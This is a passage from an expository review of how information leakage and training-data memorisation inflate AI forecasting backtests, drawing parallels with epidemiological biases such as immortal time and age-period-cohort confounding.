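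Yuan and colleagues illustrate this with a study of lipoprotein(a), a blood protein whose level can vary over time. The study compared levels in people who had just had a heart attack with levels in people who had not. No earlier measurements existed, so Yuan and colleagues simulated how the patients' levels might have risen beforehand and sampled the simulated levels at random points along the way. When they assumed a gradual rise, the association with heart attacks was only 17% to 64% of its reported size. When they assumed that levels had jumped very early and stayed high, almost all of the association remained. The simulation shows how much the published figure depends on an assumption that the study could not test, though it can't establish the true size of the effect.

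They also built models to predict childbirth from insurance records, using 30,000 women who gave birth in 2015 and 30,000 who did not. One set of models was trained on a single month of records from three months before the birth. These models did well when tested on records from the same stage of pregnancy, but far worse when they had to predict from January's records who would give birth that year. They gave many women who delivered between October and December a very low probability of giving birth, and most of these women had not been pregnant in January or had only just become so. Models trained on January's records did better on this realistic test. Of the two types of model, the more complex one benefited more from the artificial test and also lost more performance in the realistic one.

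An AI backtest can have the same flaw if the tester sets the forecast date by counting back from the outcome. For example, *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 300 resolved questions and let them search for material dated up to the day before each resolution. This is reasonable for an election or a race, whose date everyone knows in advance. But if a question asks whether a minister will resign, only someone who knows the outcome can choose the day before the resignation, when the news is likely to be full of clues. A good score on such questions would be weak evidence of how well the model forecasts on an ordinary day.

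### An audit of 675 cancer trials

*Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (Fezzi, 2026) examined several kinds of leakage in one backtest, which involved predicting whether a cancer trial would run to completion or stop early. All the trials were in Phase 3, the late stage in which researchers usually compare a treatment with existing care in a large group of patients. The trial details came from the American register ClinicalTrials.gov. The test set had 675 trials that began after 2015, of which 166 stopped early. Across the full dataset, only 16% of stopped trials were recorded as stopping for lack of benefit, and many had struggled to recruit patients, so stopping early does not mean that the drug failed.

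Fezzi's main measure is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". Suppose we pick one completed trial and one stopped trial at random. The AUC is the probability that the forecaster gave the completed trial the higher chance of completion, with ties counting as half:

AUC = P(*f*꜀ > *f*ₛ) + ½ P(*f*꜀ = *f*ₛ)

Here *f*꜀ is the forecast for the completed trial and *f*ₛ is the forecast for the stopped one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The 509 completed and 166 stopped trials form 84,494 such pairs. Unlike the Brier score, the AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so halving every probability would leave it unchanged.

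The first leak was in the trial register. When a trial begins, its entry lists the number of patients the investigators plan to enrol. After the trial ends, the entry lists the number who actually enrolled, which for a stopped trial includes only those who joined before it stopped. The median stopped trial had enrolled 47% of its planned number, compared with 102% for the median completed trial. Ranking the trials by the ratio of actual to planned enrolment gave an AUC of 0.755, without any model. Planned enrolment alone, the only enrolment figure a forecaster would have had at the start, gave an AUC of 0.455, no better than guessing.

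Fezzi also trained a conventional statistical model on the register's data. Its AUC was 0.716 with actual enrolment and 0.556 without it, so about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing came from enrolment, which partly recorded the outcome. The four language models' AUCs fell much less when Fezzi removed enrolment, by between 0.024 and 0.051.

One reason may be that the models had already learned about many of the trials. Fezzi showed them each trial's design without its title, registration number or enrolment, and asked them to identify it. They gave the exact eight-digit registration number for 43% to 69% of the trials, too many to be explained by guessing. Asking them whether they recognised a trial didn't help, because they answered yes for at least 89% of them. In another test, Fezzi gave the models only the title and registration number and invited them to use their memory.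 Their AUCs were within 0.016 of those with the full design, so the design details added almost nothing.

| Model | Trials identified exactly | AUC with full record | AUC without enrolment | AUC on 136 later trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 0.923 | 0.899 | 0.722 |
| GPT-5.5 | 63% | 0.874 | 0.844 | 0.647 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 43% | 0.868 | 0.828 | 0.590 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 46% | 0.767 | 0.716 | 0.574 |

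Testers often check for memory by grouping past trials by when their results appeared and seeing whether a model does worse on the newest group. That check would have missed this. Without enrolment data, Claude's AUC was 0.915 for the oldest group and 0.886 for the newest. The conventional model, which has no memory of the trials, was given enrolment data, and its AUC fell from 0.789 to 0.550. This makes it look as if the newer trials were harder and Claude predicted them well through skill.

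Fezzi shows that this reading is wrong. Even the newest group was not new to Claude, because all the trials had reached their main completion date before its training cutoff, and Claude could identify 66% of that group. The conventional model did worse because the enrolment leak had changed. In the oldest group, the median enrolment was 63 patients for stopped trials and 311 for completed ones. In the newest group, it was 358 for stopped trials and 228.5 for completed ones, so low enrolment no longer indicated that a trial had stopped.

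For a fairer test, Fezzi used 136 trials whose status in the register became final on or after December 1, 2025, GPT-5.5's training cutoff. Fezzi gave the models each entry as it stood before the status changed, without the enrolment data. Their AUCs fell to between 0.57 and 0.72. Claude and GPT-5.5 still did better than chance, but the confidence intervals for the other two models included 0.5, which is chance level.

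Even in this test, Claude could have seen the outcomes of 93 of the 136 trials, because its cutoff was June 2026. The register can also lag well behind events, and 27 of the trials had reached their main completion date before 2024. The scores might also be lower partly because these trials were harder to predict, not only because the models could no longer use their memory.

Fezzi tested for the influence of memory by comparing models with different cutoffs. If Claude beat GPT-5.5 because it remembered more outcomes, its lead should have been larger on the 93 trials that only Claude could have seen than on the other 43, which became final from July 2026, after both cutoffs. Instead, its lead was 0.010 on the 93 trials and 0.237 on the 43, a difference of −0.227 with a 95% interval from −0.447 to −0.042. Two similar comparisons involving Gemini pointed the same way, but their intervals included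 zero.

This is weak evidence against memory as the source of Claude's lead. Only nine of the 43 trials stopped early, so moving one of those nine from the bottom of a model's ranking to the top would lower its AUC by 0.11. All three comparisons also rely on the same 43 trials. Even if Claude's lead doesn't come from memory, both models may still remember many outcomes, as the identification test suggests they do.

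### How well the repairs work

Overwritten data is the easiest leak to repair if the source keeps its old versions. Fezzi downloaded every earlier version of each trial's entry and saw which fields had changed. Once enrolment was removed, using the first version of each entry instead of the current one changed the models' AUCs by no more than 0.014, so the other edits leaked little information. Many sources don't keep old versions. *Pitfalls* gives the example of Enron, the American energy company, which drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002. Many financial databases no longer show the original figures.

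For web pages, the equivalent is an archived snapshot, a copy saved before the outcome. A saved copy doesn't change, so it can't pick up later news through page updates or lists of related stories. El Lahib and colleagues recommend snapshots but did not test them. They describe one system that saves pages in advance but uses present-day Google to rank them, so later events can still affect which pages the model sees first. A simpler or older search method would avoid this but would probably find pages that are less useful. Snapshots also contain only what someone thought to save. As models with later training cutoffs appear, testers need new questions and new snapshots.

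The alternative is to search the live web and filter the results. Ma and colleagues measured the effect by giving four models the same 300 questions under three conditions:

| Search results the models could see | Score out of 100, range across four models |
|---|---|
| None | 41–45 |
| Date filter, plus a check of each result's content | 56–61 |
| Date filter only | 72–73 |

Checking the content of the search results lowered the scores by 13 to 16 points. The best and worst of 27 model configurations differed by only 11 points in the main test, so the choice of filter can matter more than the choice of model. Removing leaks explains only part of the drop, because the check discarded almost 60% of the results, including schedules and speculation that a forecaster could legitimately have read at the time.

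The check also missed some leaks. In an audit of 10,000 results that had passed it, 137 (1.37%) contained later facts. If leaks are spread evenly, a model that reads eight such results for a question has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one leak. Tan and colleagues had similar success in LEAF, where they kept a news item only if two language models agreed on its date and authenticity. Experts who reviewed 500 cases found leaks in 43 (8.6%) without this step and in 8 (1.6%) with it.

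Zhang and colleagues checked the model's reasoning as well as its sources. Their system removes claims it cannot date to before the forecast, searches again, and bases the final forecast only on claims that pass. On older questions with Qwen3.5, this reduced later claims' share of the influence from 13.1% to 1.8%. The model's accuracy, measured as one minus the Brier score, fell only from 85.4% to 83.9%. On questions that resolved after the training cutoffs, 3% to 4% of the influence still came from later claims.

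Even a filter that catches every leak can bias a test. Suppose an article wrongly predicted that a bill would fail, and its publisher later added a note that the bill had passed. A forecaster at the time would have read the misleading prediction, but the filter removes the whole article because of the note. The model never sees the prediction, so its score may be too high. *Pitfalls* raises this problem, which is hard to solve without a copy of the original page.

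None of these fixes removes what a model learned in training, so testers still need events from after the model's cutoff, preferably after its release.

### Leaks that can reach a live test

A live test prevents most of these problems, provided the model runs before the outcome is public. Ma and colleagues found that one of their questions, about a race in Monaco, had a recorded resolution date later than the race. The models could read material published up to a cutoff date, and a report of the race was online by then. A live test has the same weakness if it accepts forecasts until the official resolution date rather than only until the event. A model may also run too late by accident, for instance if it fails to respond before the deadline and the organisers run it again the next day.

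Organisers can exclude any run made after the outcome could have been public, and they should set this rule in advance. Ma and colleagues kept the Monaco question in their results because removing questions after seeing the models' answers would have changed what the test measured.

Revised data can also affect the scoring of a live test. In some ForecastBench questions, forecasters predict whether a figure, such as a euro interest rate, will be higher on a later date than on the day forecasts are due. If the publisher revises the starting figure in the meantime, the organisers may score the forecast against a number that the forecaster never saw. Saving a copy of the data on the due date prevents this.

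Finally, a benchmark can use recent events without being a live test. Tan and colleagues call LEAF a "living" benchmark because they keep adding data from after the models' training cutoffs, which protects against training contamination. But LEAF's software searched for articles after the forecast dates had passed, and later news could get in only because of that delay.

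## Whether test scores alone can reveal leakage

Tan and colleagues compared LEAF scores from before and after the models' training cutoffs, a common check for training contamination. A model that has memorized outcomes should score higher on events from before its cutoff than on later ones. The check needs only dated questions and a published cutoff, so almost anyone can run it. However, scores can also drop after the cutoff for other reasons.

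*Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) reports a typical result from 120 series of search-trend data. The errors of Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 were about 15% and 12% larger after June 2024, the cutoff for both models, than before it. The errors of two specialised time-series models, whose training data could not have included the series, changed by less than 2%. A natural explanation is that the language models had memorised some of the earlier data.

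*WorldReasoner* (2026) also found that models forecast worse after their cutoffs when they had only the question and no search tool. It suggests that the models' apparent ability may partly reflect "stale or memorized knowledge". Stale knowledge only makes a model out of date, whereas a model that memorised an outcome didn't forecast it.

### Skill, recency and leakage

In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) divide a backtest score into three parts. Skill is what the tester wants to measure. Recency is legitimate knowledge that fades with distance from the cutoff. Leakage, in their sense, is information about the outcome that the model picked up in training.

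Suppose a model's training data ends in December 2025, and a tester asks it about unemployment in January and in October 2026. The training data includes figures from autumn 2025, which are a much better guide to January than to October. The model will probably do worse on October, even though neither answer was in its training data. If the tester compares scores for an early period with scores for a late one, this decline will look just like leakage.

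To measure the effect, Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models on ForecastBench's market questions. They scored each model only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after its cutoff, so that it could not have memorised the outcomes. The score was the model's improvement on the crowd's forecast, measured in squared error. They then split each model's questions at the median resolution date and compared the two halves.

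Four of the five models did significantly better on the older half, by 0.044 to 0.061. The gap between the superforecasters and the best model in ForecastBench's first round was only 0.026. Anyone using the usual check would have concluded that leakage affected all four models.

The exception was MiniMax-M3, with a gap of 0.017 that could easily be due to chance. Its cutoff was January 2026, so its questions covered only a few months. When Zhang and Stadie limited the questions for all five models to March through July 2026, the gaps shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant. The size of the gap seems to depend on how long a period the questions cover.

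They also treat this as evidence that the published cutoffs are accurate, which is less convincing. If GPT-5's training data ran a few months past its stated cutoff of September 2024, memory could have raised its scores on the oldest questions, and the gap would still disappear in a test limited to 2026. Recency is the simpler explanation for four models from three developers, but the experiment doesn't rule out some leakage.

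Epidemiologists would call this test a negative control. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) defines a negative-control outcome as one that the exposure cannot cause but that is subject to the same biases as the outcome under study. If the exposure still appears to affect it, something is wrong with the comparison.

Flu vaccination in older people is a well-known example. Vaccinated people go to hospital less often, but the vaccine can't prevent flu before the flu season begins. *Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* describes a study in which the association between vaccination and hospital admission was virtually the same before and during the season. In a study of about 140,000 older people in Manitoba, *Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness in the Elderly Based on Administrative Databases* found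 that the vaccine appeared even more effective before the season. The likely reason is that vaccinated people were already healthier. Questions from after the cutoff are like the weeks before the season, because memory can't affect the scores but other biases can.

### Why more questions do not help

Zhang and Stadie prove that no number of questions can solve the problem if the tester has only the forecasts and outcomes. Let *g* be the time from the training cutoff to a question's resolution, so that *g* is negative for questions that resolved before the cutoff. Let *m*(*g*) be the model's average squared error at that distance, *m*₀(*g*) the error it would have with legitimate information alone, and *L*(*g*) the amount by which leakage reduces the error. Then

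*m*(*g*) = *m*₀(*g*) − *L*(*g*).

The proof assumes that leakage never makes the average error worse, and that there is none after the cutoff. The tester wants to know the inflation *B*, which is the average of *L*(*g*) over questions from before the cutoff. But the tester observes only *m*(*g*), and the scores show only that

0 ≤ *B* ≤ E[1 − *m*(*g*) | *g* < 0],

where E means the average, here over questions that resolved before the cutoff. Every value in this range fits the data equally well.

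To prove this, let *t* be any number from 0 to 1, and suppose the honest error before the cutoff was *m* + *t*(1 − *m*). This is a possible squared error, since it lies between *m* and 1. The leakage it implies, *t*(1 − *m*), is never negative, and subtracting it gives exactly the scores the tester saw. As *t* goes from 0 to 1, *B* takes every value in the range.

Suppose a model's average squared error before the cutoff is 0.10. Leakage could have lowered that error by anything from 0 to 0.90. Testing ten times as many questions would estimate the error more precisely, but it would not narrow that range.

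The top of this range is absurd, since a model without leakage would have to give full probability to the wrong answer on every question. A tester might reasonably assume that the error without leakage is at most 0.25, the score from always answering 0.5. That would narrow the range to between 0 and 0.15, which is still wide, and the assumption doesn't come from the scores.

The theorem also means that steady scores do not prove that a test is free of leakage. The earlier questions may have been harder, and leakage may have raised the scores on them to match the later ones. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1's score on its five leading predictions was 0.744 in the earlier period and 0.728 in the later one, a difference of 0.016 with a 95% interval from −0.053 to 0.085. The paper rightly avoids calling its benchmark free of contamination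 on this basis, because the two periods also differed in the number of papers and perhaps in the difficulty of the topics.

### The age-period-cohort problem

Epidemiologists have a similar difficulty when they study how disease rates change over time. *An Assessment and Extension of the Mechanism-Based Approach* describes three kinds of effect. Age effects come from people growing older, as when the heart weakens. Period effects come from the calendar year, as when a famine raises death rates. Cohort effects are differences between generations, often due to shared experiences early in life.

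These effects are hard to separate because a person's birth year is the current year minus their age. For any number *s*,

*s* × (age − period + cohort) = 0.

*Some simulations of age-period-cohort analysis applying Bayesian regularization* explains that a researcher can add *s* to the yearly slopes for age and cohort, subtract *s* from the slope for period, and fit the data exactly as well. Researchers often add an assumption to get a single answer, but *Age-period-cohort analysis with a constant-relative-variation constraint* warns that different assumptions can lead to contradictory results. *Time-to-event estimation of birth prevalence trends* gives an example from autism research, where a critic pointed out that one study's method could as easily have led to the opposite conclusion.

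AI tests also involve three linked quantities. The question's date corresponds to the period, the model's training cutoff to its birth year, and the time since the cutoff to its age. If several models' scores fall steadily from month to month, their knowledge may be going out of date. Another possibility is that the questions are getting harder and each newer model is more skilful than the last. If the trends are straight lines, both explanations can fit the same scores.

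Zhang and Stadie's problem is in one respect worse than the one in age-period-cohort analysis, where only the straight-line trends are inseparable and researchers can still work out which effect is behind a bend or a sudden jump. Before a model's cutoff, the whole curve of its performance without leakage is unknown. But if we assume that performance without leakage changes gradually, a sudden jump at the cutoff would point to leakage.

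### What a partial memory is worth

A model doesn't need to remember an outcome clearly for leakage to matter. It may have read text that made the outcome seem more likely. Zhang and Stadie represent this as a pull from the honest forecast *h* towards the actual outcome *Y*, which is 0 or 1:

*P* = (1 − *w*)*h* + *wY*.

The weight *w* is 0 if the model uses no leaked information and 1 if it fully remembers the answer. The remaining error is *P* − *Y* = (1 − *w*)(*h* − *Y*). If *b*₀ = (*h* − *Y*)² is the honest squared error, the new squared error is (1 − *w*)²*b*₀, and the gain from leakage is

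*b*₀ − (1 − *w*)²*b*₀ = *b*₀*w*(2 − *w*).

Suppose the forecast without leakage is 0.3 and the event occurs, so the squared error *b*₀ is 0.49. If *w* = 0.5, the forecast rises to 0.65 and the squared error falls to 0.1225. This gain of 0.3675 is 75% of the 0.49 that full recall of the answer would give. Even *w* = 0.3 gives 51% of the full gain.

The gain from remembering an answer also depends on how wrong the forecast would have been without leakage. If the model would have given the correct outcome a probability of 0.9 anyway, remembering it perfectly improves the score by only 0.01. A contamination rate, such as the share of questions whose answers appeared in the training data, is therefore a poor guide to how much the score is inflated. Remembering a few surprising outcomes can inflate it more than remembering many expected ones.

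The formula assumes that leaked information always moves the forecast towards the truth. A model that absorbed a false rumour would break this assumption.

### Looking for a jump at the cutoff

Zhang and Stadie propose two ways to measure leakage, each of which brings in information from outside the scores. The first is regression discontinuity, a method that economists use when a rule changes sharply at a known point. The tester plots the model's error against each question's distance from the cutoff, estimates the error just before and just after the cutoff, and subtracts:

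*J* = *m*(just after) − *m*(just before) = *L*(just before).

This works if honest performance changes smoothly through the cutoff while memory stops there. The outside information is the date of the cutoff.

The result applies only to questions near the cutoff. To estimate leakage over the whole backtest, the tester must extend the curve of leakage-free scores backwards from the period after the cutoff, and the estimate can depend heavily on the shape of that curve. When Zhang and Stadie tried this with one version of GPT-4o on dated coding problems, the estimated correction ranged from −0.175 to +0.102.

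Leakage may also fade gradually toward the cutoff. Events from the last weeks before it have had little time to appear in web text, so the model may have learned few of them. Some outcomes from just after the cutoff are also almost settled beforehand, such as an election with decisive polls. Both effects shrink the jump in scores at the cutoff, so a small jump doesn't rule out serious leakage on questions about earlier events.

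### Comparing with a clean model

The second method, difference-in-differences, compares the tested model with a clean model that could not have seen any of the outcomes. The tester measures how much each model's error rises from the earlier period to the later one, using a comparable mix of questions, and subtracts the clean model's rise from the tested model's.

Suppose the tested model's error rises from 0.12 to 0.17, while the clean model's rises from 0.15 to 0.18. The increases are 0.05 and 0.03, so the estimated inflation is 0.02, and the corrected error for the earlier period is 0.14. The clean model doesn't have to be equally good, because only the changes matter. Fezzi used similar reasoning to compare Claude's lead over GPT-5.5 on two groups of cancer trials.

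This method is closely related to the flu example. *Using Negative Control Outcomes and Difference-in-Differences Analysis to Estimate Treatment Effects* cites work that uses people's earlier outcomes as a negative control, since the treatment cannot have affected them. Any difference between the groups before treatment must have another cause.

The comparison works only if, without leakage, both models' performance would have changed by the same amount. A weak or very old model may know so little about recent events that its error stays flat as time passes. The tester then mistakes the normal rise in the other model's error for leakage. When Zhang and Stadie deliberately used GPT-3.5 Turbo, with a cutoff of September 2021, as the clean model for Qwen3.5, the estimated leakage rose from 0.020 to 0.055. If the clean model's error grows faster than the tested model's would without leakage,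 the comparison underestimates leakage.

The time-series result at the start of this section may have the same flaw. The specialised models forecast mainly from patterns in the numbers, so they have little knowledge of the world that could become outdated. Their stable errors suggest that the series did not become harder to predict, but they don't show whether the language models did worse because they had not memorised the later data or only because their knowledge was out of date.

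### A test with planted leakage

To check their methods against a known answer, Zhang and Stadie created leakage on purpose. They further trained two copies of the same Qwen3.5 model on about 95 million tokens (pieces of words), including news-style documents about the subjects of 988 forecasting questions. One copy's documents stated the outcomes and the other's had them removed, so both copies gained the same background knowledge but only the first learned the answers. All of the questions resolved before April 2026, which served as an artificial cutoff.

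The number of copies of each document varied randomly from 0 to 64. With no copies, the two models did equally well. One copy reduced the informed model's squared error by about 0.01, 16 copies by about 0.04 and 64 copies by 0.063. At 64 copies the estimated *w* was 0.42, which by the formula should give about 66% of the benefit of full memory. As the formula also predicts, the gain was larger on harder questions, rising from 0.010 on the easiest fifth to 0.128 on the hardest. The gain there was still smaller than predicted, because the model used the leaked answers less.

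Zhang and Stadie also reanalysed Hubble, a set of models that other researchers trained from scratch on data that deliberately included benchmark questions. One copy of a question raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, and 16 copies raised it by about 21.

The jump method detected the planted leakage in the Qwen models. At the artificial cutoff, the jump was 0.052 for the model that had learned the outcomes and 0.012 for the other. But the true gain from leakage, averaged over the questions with planted documents, was 0.024, less than half the 0.052 jump.

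Because 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", the informed model became more inclined to answer "no" to every question. This hurt its accuracy little before the cutoff, when fewer than one in five questions resolved as "yes". After the cutoff, more than a third did, and the model's error rose by 0.028. The jump therefore reflects both what the model gained from memory and the harm the leaked documents did to its other forecasts.

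This experiment was an easy test of whether the methods can separate leakage from recency. The ordinary before-and-after gap was 0.053 for the informed model and only 0.001 for the other, so that gap alone would have distinguished them just as well. The methods are most useful where models without leakage also show large gaps, as four of the five leading models did.

### Results for leading models

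Zhang and Stadie then applied difference-in-differences to five models, comparing questions that resolved before and after July 2025. They chose GPT-5, whose cutoff preceded all the questions, as the clean model because its performance on later questions was closest to that of Qwen3.5, their main target. They made this choice before looking at the leakage estimates.

| Model | Simple gap | Gap after subtracting GPT-5's (95% interval) | Smallest effect the test would usually detect |
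|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.060 | 0.020 (−0.063 to 0.074) | 0.098 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.039 | 0.000 (−0.039 to 0.026) | 0.046 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.024 | −0.016 (−0.058 to 0.010) | 0.047 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.009 | −0.031 (−0.076 to −0.002) | 0.052 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.006 | −0.034 (−0.088 to 0.000) | 0.062 |

All five simple gaps were positive, but only MiniMax-M3's was statistically significant. None of the corrected gaps was significantly positive. These results rule out little, because the test would often miss leakage worth less than about 0.05, or less than about 0.10 for Qwen3.5 (last column). July 2025 also probably falls within Qwen3.5's training period, because its developer gives the cutoff only as 2026. If the model had memorized outcomes from before and after that month equally well, the method would not detect the leakage.

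Epidemiologists need the same caution when they check for bias. *Spotlight influenza*, a Finnish study of flu vaccination, judged remaining bias unlikely if the adjusted results showed no significant link between vaccination and hospital admissions outside the flu season. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) point out in *Negative controls* that such a result can't prove there is no bias, because two biases may cancel out, or a bias too small to detect in the control comparison may accompany a larger one in the main comparison.

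The only positive finding among the forecasting models was for GPT-5.5. ForecastBench had kept forecasts that two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1, made before the outcomes were known. These forecasts were an unusually good reference because they could not contain leakage. GPT-5.5's advantage over them dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, with a 95% interval from 0.057 to 0.124.

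The drop remained significant when Zhang and Stadie used questions from 60 or 120 days either side of the cutoff instead of 90. It was also larger than any drop they found at dates with no cutoff, the largest of which was 0.048. However, the main estimate uses only 60 questions from before the cutoff. A comparison with models from other developers gave a drop of 0.034, which was not significant, perhaps because those models had cutoffs in January 2026 and their training data could include many of the same outcomes. This is good evidence of some leakage in GPT-5.5. But we shouldn't subtract 0.078 from its scores, because the planted-leakage test showed that a jump can be much larger than the gain from memorized outcomes.

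The clearest drops were on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems labeled with their contest dates. GPT-4o's success rate dropped by 9 percentage points at its cutoff in October 2023, after allowing for changes in other models' scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's dropped by 9.5 points at its cutoff in April 2024, though this result became marginal after an adjustment for difficulty. Neither model had a significant drop at any other date tested.

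The method was less reliable with newer models. Its estimate for GPT-5 was −0.119, which would mean that leakage had lowered GPT-5's performance. More likely, the comparison models improved more than GPT-5 on later problems, which violates the assumption that the models' performance would change together without leakage.

### How the wording of questions changes the signal

Scores can drop after the cutoff for one set of questions but not for another based on the same source material. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write 1,643 questions from mathematics and physics papers published over 26 months. Each question had a definite answer and needed several steps of reasoning. Eight models did slightly better on questions from papers published after their cutoffs, by 2.2 percentage points on average.

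The researchers then made fill-in-the-blank questions by removing important terms from the abstracts of 400 of the same papers. This time, the three models they tested scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower after their cutoffs. On abstracts from an earlier benchmark, the drops were 3.5 to 5.3 points. An abstract with missing words may be close enough to the original for a model to recall it, but a model has less to recognise in a newly written problem.

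Rewording questions can also remove an existing drop in scores after a model's cutoff. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did worse on LiveCodeBench problems from after their cutoffs, but neither model showed a clear drop once a language model had reworded the problems without changing their solutions. On questions from Wikipedia's record of current events, rewording turned GPT-4's drop of 1.0 point into a rise of 2.8 points, while GPT-4o mini's drop shrank from 7.6 points to 5.0.

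The reworded tests may still have been contaminated. Zhang, Dev and colleagues also examined OLMo 2, a model with public training data, using 40 papers they knew it had trained on. They estimated which training documents most influenced its answers. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the newly written ones, even though the model had trained on the papers in both cases.

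Rewording probably lowers *w* in the formula, because the model makes less use of what it has memorised. That would reduce the inflation, which is a good reason to reword questions. But it also weakens the signal that testers look for, so they can infer little about what was in the training data from a missing drop. The average rise of 2.2 points is unexplained. The researchers suggest that later papers may have contained more trivial results, which would make the questions easier. Differences in difficulty could equally create a drop elsewhere.

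### When scores decline in a live test

Scores can decline over time without contamination. A model can't have memorized the outcomes in a properly run live test, but its scores may still get worse from one round to the next because its knowledge is out of date or the questions have become harder.

Adding a second model doesn't necessarily show whether scores are falling because the models' knowledge is ageing or because the questions are getting harder, which is the age-period-cohort problem again. Even if the models have different cutoffs, their knowledge gets a month older every month, so either explanation could account for scores that fall at the same rate. Comparing each round's newest model instead would keep the age of the knowledge roughly constant, but newer models are also likely to be more skilful.

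Unlike epidemiologists studying birth years, testers can change what information a model has. They could run the same model on every round's questions, once with a summary of recent news and once without. If outdated information is the main cause of the decline in scores, the summary should raise scores more in later rounds. If the questions are getting harder, scores should fall even with the summary.

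## Immortal time and the choice of a starting date

A forecasting test can give a false result if the forecasters did not start at the same time, even if the tester keeps out all later information. Epidemiologists know this error from drug studies, where it has repeatedly made useless medicines appear to save lives.

### How a useless drug can appear to work

Suppose 1,000 patients leave hospital with the same disease. In the first month, 100 die. Of the 900 survivors, 450 then start a drug that has no effect. In the second month, 10% of each group die, or 45 users and 45 non-users.

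An investigator later sorts the patients by whether they ever took the drug. Of the 450 users, 45 (10%) died. Of the 550 non-users, who include everyone who died in the first month, 145 (26.4%) died. The drug appears to have cut the risk of death by more than 60%.

The users could not have died in the first month, because anyone who died then never started the drug. That month was immortal time for them. The investigator attributed their survival through it to the drug and counted all the early deaths in the other group.

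If the count begins when treatment begins, 45 of 450 people die in each group and the effect disappears. The investigator can also keep the first month if it counts as untreated time for everybody. Untreated time then comes to 1,000 patient-months in the first month and 450 in the second, with 145 deaths, or 10% a month. Treated time comes to 450 patient-months with 45 deaths, also 10% a month.

A tempting half-measure is to follow users from their first dose and non-users from discharge. Morita, Matsuura and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Time-related Bias With Non-user Control*, show why this fails. Let *r* be the monthly risk of death, the same for everyone, and *s* the share of all patients who later start the drug. In their first month of treatment, users die at the rate *r*. But all the deaths in the first month after discharge fall among the non-users, who make up only 1 − *s*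 of the patients, so their rate is *r*/(1 − *s*). The ratio between the groups is

*r* ÷ [*r*/(1 − *s*)] = 1 − *s*.

In the example *s* is 0.45, so the useless drug still appears to cut the death rate by 45%, from 18.2% to 10%.

*Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs* (Yang, Burgess and Schooling, 2025) explains the problem by asking whether winning a Nobel Prize lengthens life. The prize usually comes years after the discovery, so a winner must live long enough to receive it. Counting winners' survival from the award excludes those years of guaranteed survival, but the comparison group still includes scientists who died too soon to win.

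Immortal time can also arise when investigators use later events to decide who belongs in the study, for instance by excluding every scientist who died before 75. *A structural description of biases that generate immortal time* (2024) argues that the usual name, immortal time bias, misidentifies the cause. The bias comes from how investigators select or classify people, and the immortal time is a result of those choices.

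### Inhaled steroids and ovarian cancer

Suissa found this error in several studies of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a largely irreversible narrowing of the airways. The first study followed 22,620 patients over 65 who had left hospital in Ontario. Patients counted as users if they filled a prescription for an inhaled corticosteroid, an anti-inflammatory drug, within 90 days of discharge, and 11,481 did. Follow-up began on the day of discharge for both users and non-users. The death rate was 29% lower among users (hazard ratio 0.71, 95% interval 0.65–0.78).

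A patient who died in the second week had little time to fill a prescription and would usually count as a non-user. Suissa used rounded figures to show how much this could matter. Suppose each group had 12,000 patients and 9,000 person-years of follow-up (a person-year is one person followed for one year), with 1,000 deaths among users and 1,400 among non-users. The rates are 11.1 and 15.6 deaths per 100 person-years, which gives the ratio of 0.71. If users waited 45 days on average for their first prescription, about 1,500 of their person-years came before treatment. Moving those years to the untreated group changes the rates to 1,000/7,500 and 1,400/10,500, which are both 13.3 per 100, so the benefit disappears.

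That perfect match depends on an average wait of 45 days, which Suissa assumed because it is the middle of the 90-day window. With an average wait of 20 days, the ratio would be about 0.83 and some of the apparent benefit would remain. Better evidence comes from Saskatchewan, where Suissa's team had prescription dates for 979 similar patients. The Ontario method gave a hazard ratio of 0.69. When the team counted each patient as untreated until the first prescription, the ratio was 1.00 (0.79–1.26). TORCH, a large randomised trial, later compared the steroid alone with a placebo and found a hazard ratio for death of 1.06 (0.89–1.27).

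The error is easy to miss. Another COPD study made it even though its title described its designs as free of immortal time bias. The investigators soundly defined users as the 1,091 patients who had a prescription on the day of discharge, but they counted as non-users only the 538 who never received the drug during the following year. They left out 2,769 patients who started it later, all of whom had survived long enough to do so. They reported a ratio of 0.69 for readmission or death. Suissa calculates that it would have been 1.48 if they had counted everyone without a prescription on the day of discharge as a non-user. This doesn't show that the drug is harmful, since doctors may have prescribed it to sicker patients first.

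Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026) describe a more deliberate test in *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*. Researchers used several designs to estimate the effect of a chemotherapy for ovarian cancer. A design with immortal time gave a hazard ratio of 0.56 (0.49–0.64), which looks like a large benefit. When the researchers copied the design of a real trial, the ratio was 1.12 (0.96–1.28), compatible with the trial's result.

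The same review gives two further cases:

| Treatment | Ratio with immortal time | Ratio with aligned dates | Randomised trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inhaled steroids for COPD (Saskatchewan) | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| Chemotherapy for ovarian cancer | 0.56 | 1.12 | Compatible with the aligned result |
| Shorter rather than longer chemotherapy for colon cancer | 3.33 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Statins and the risk of cancer | 0.23 | 1.02 | No effect |

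In the colon cancer studies, the error made short courses of treatment look dangerous, because patients who died early had necessarily received a short course. The statin figures are not strictly comparable, because 0.23 is an odds ratio for lung cancer among people who had taken the drugs for more than four years. Immortal time was also not that study's only flaw, since it included people who were already taking statins when it began.

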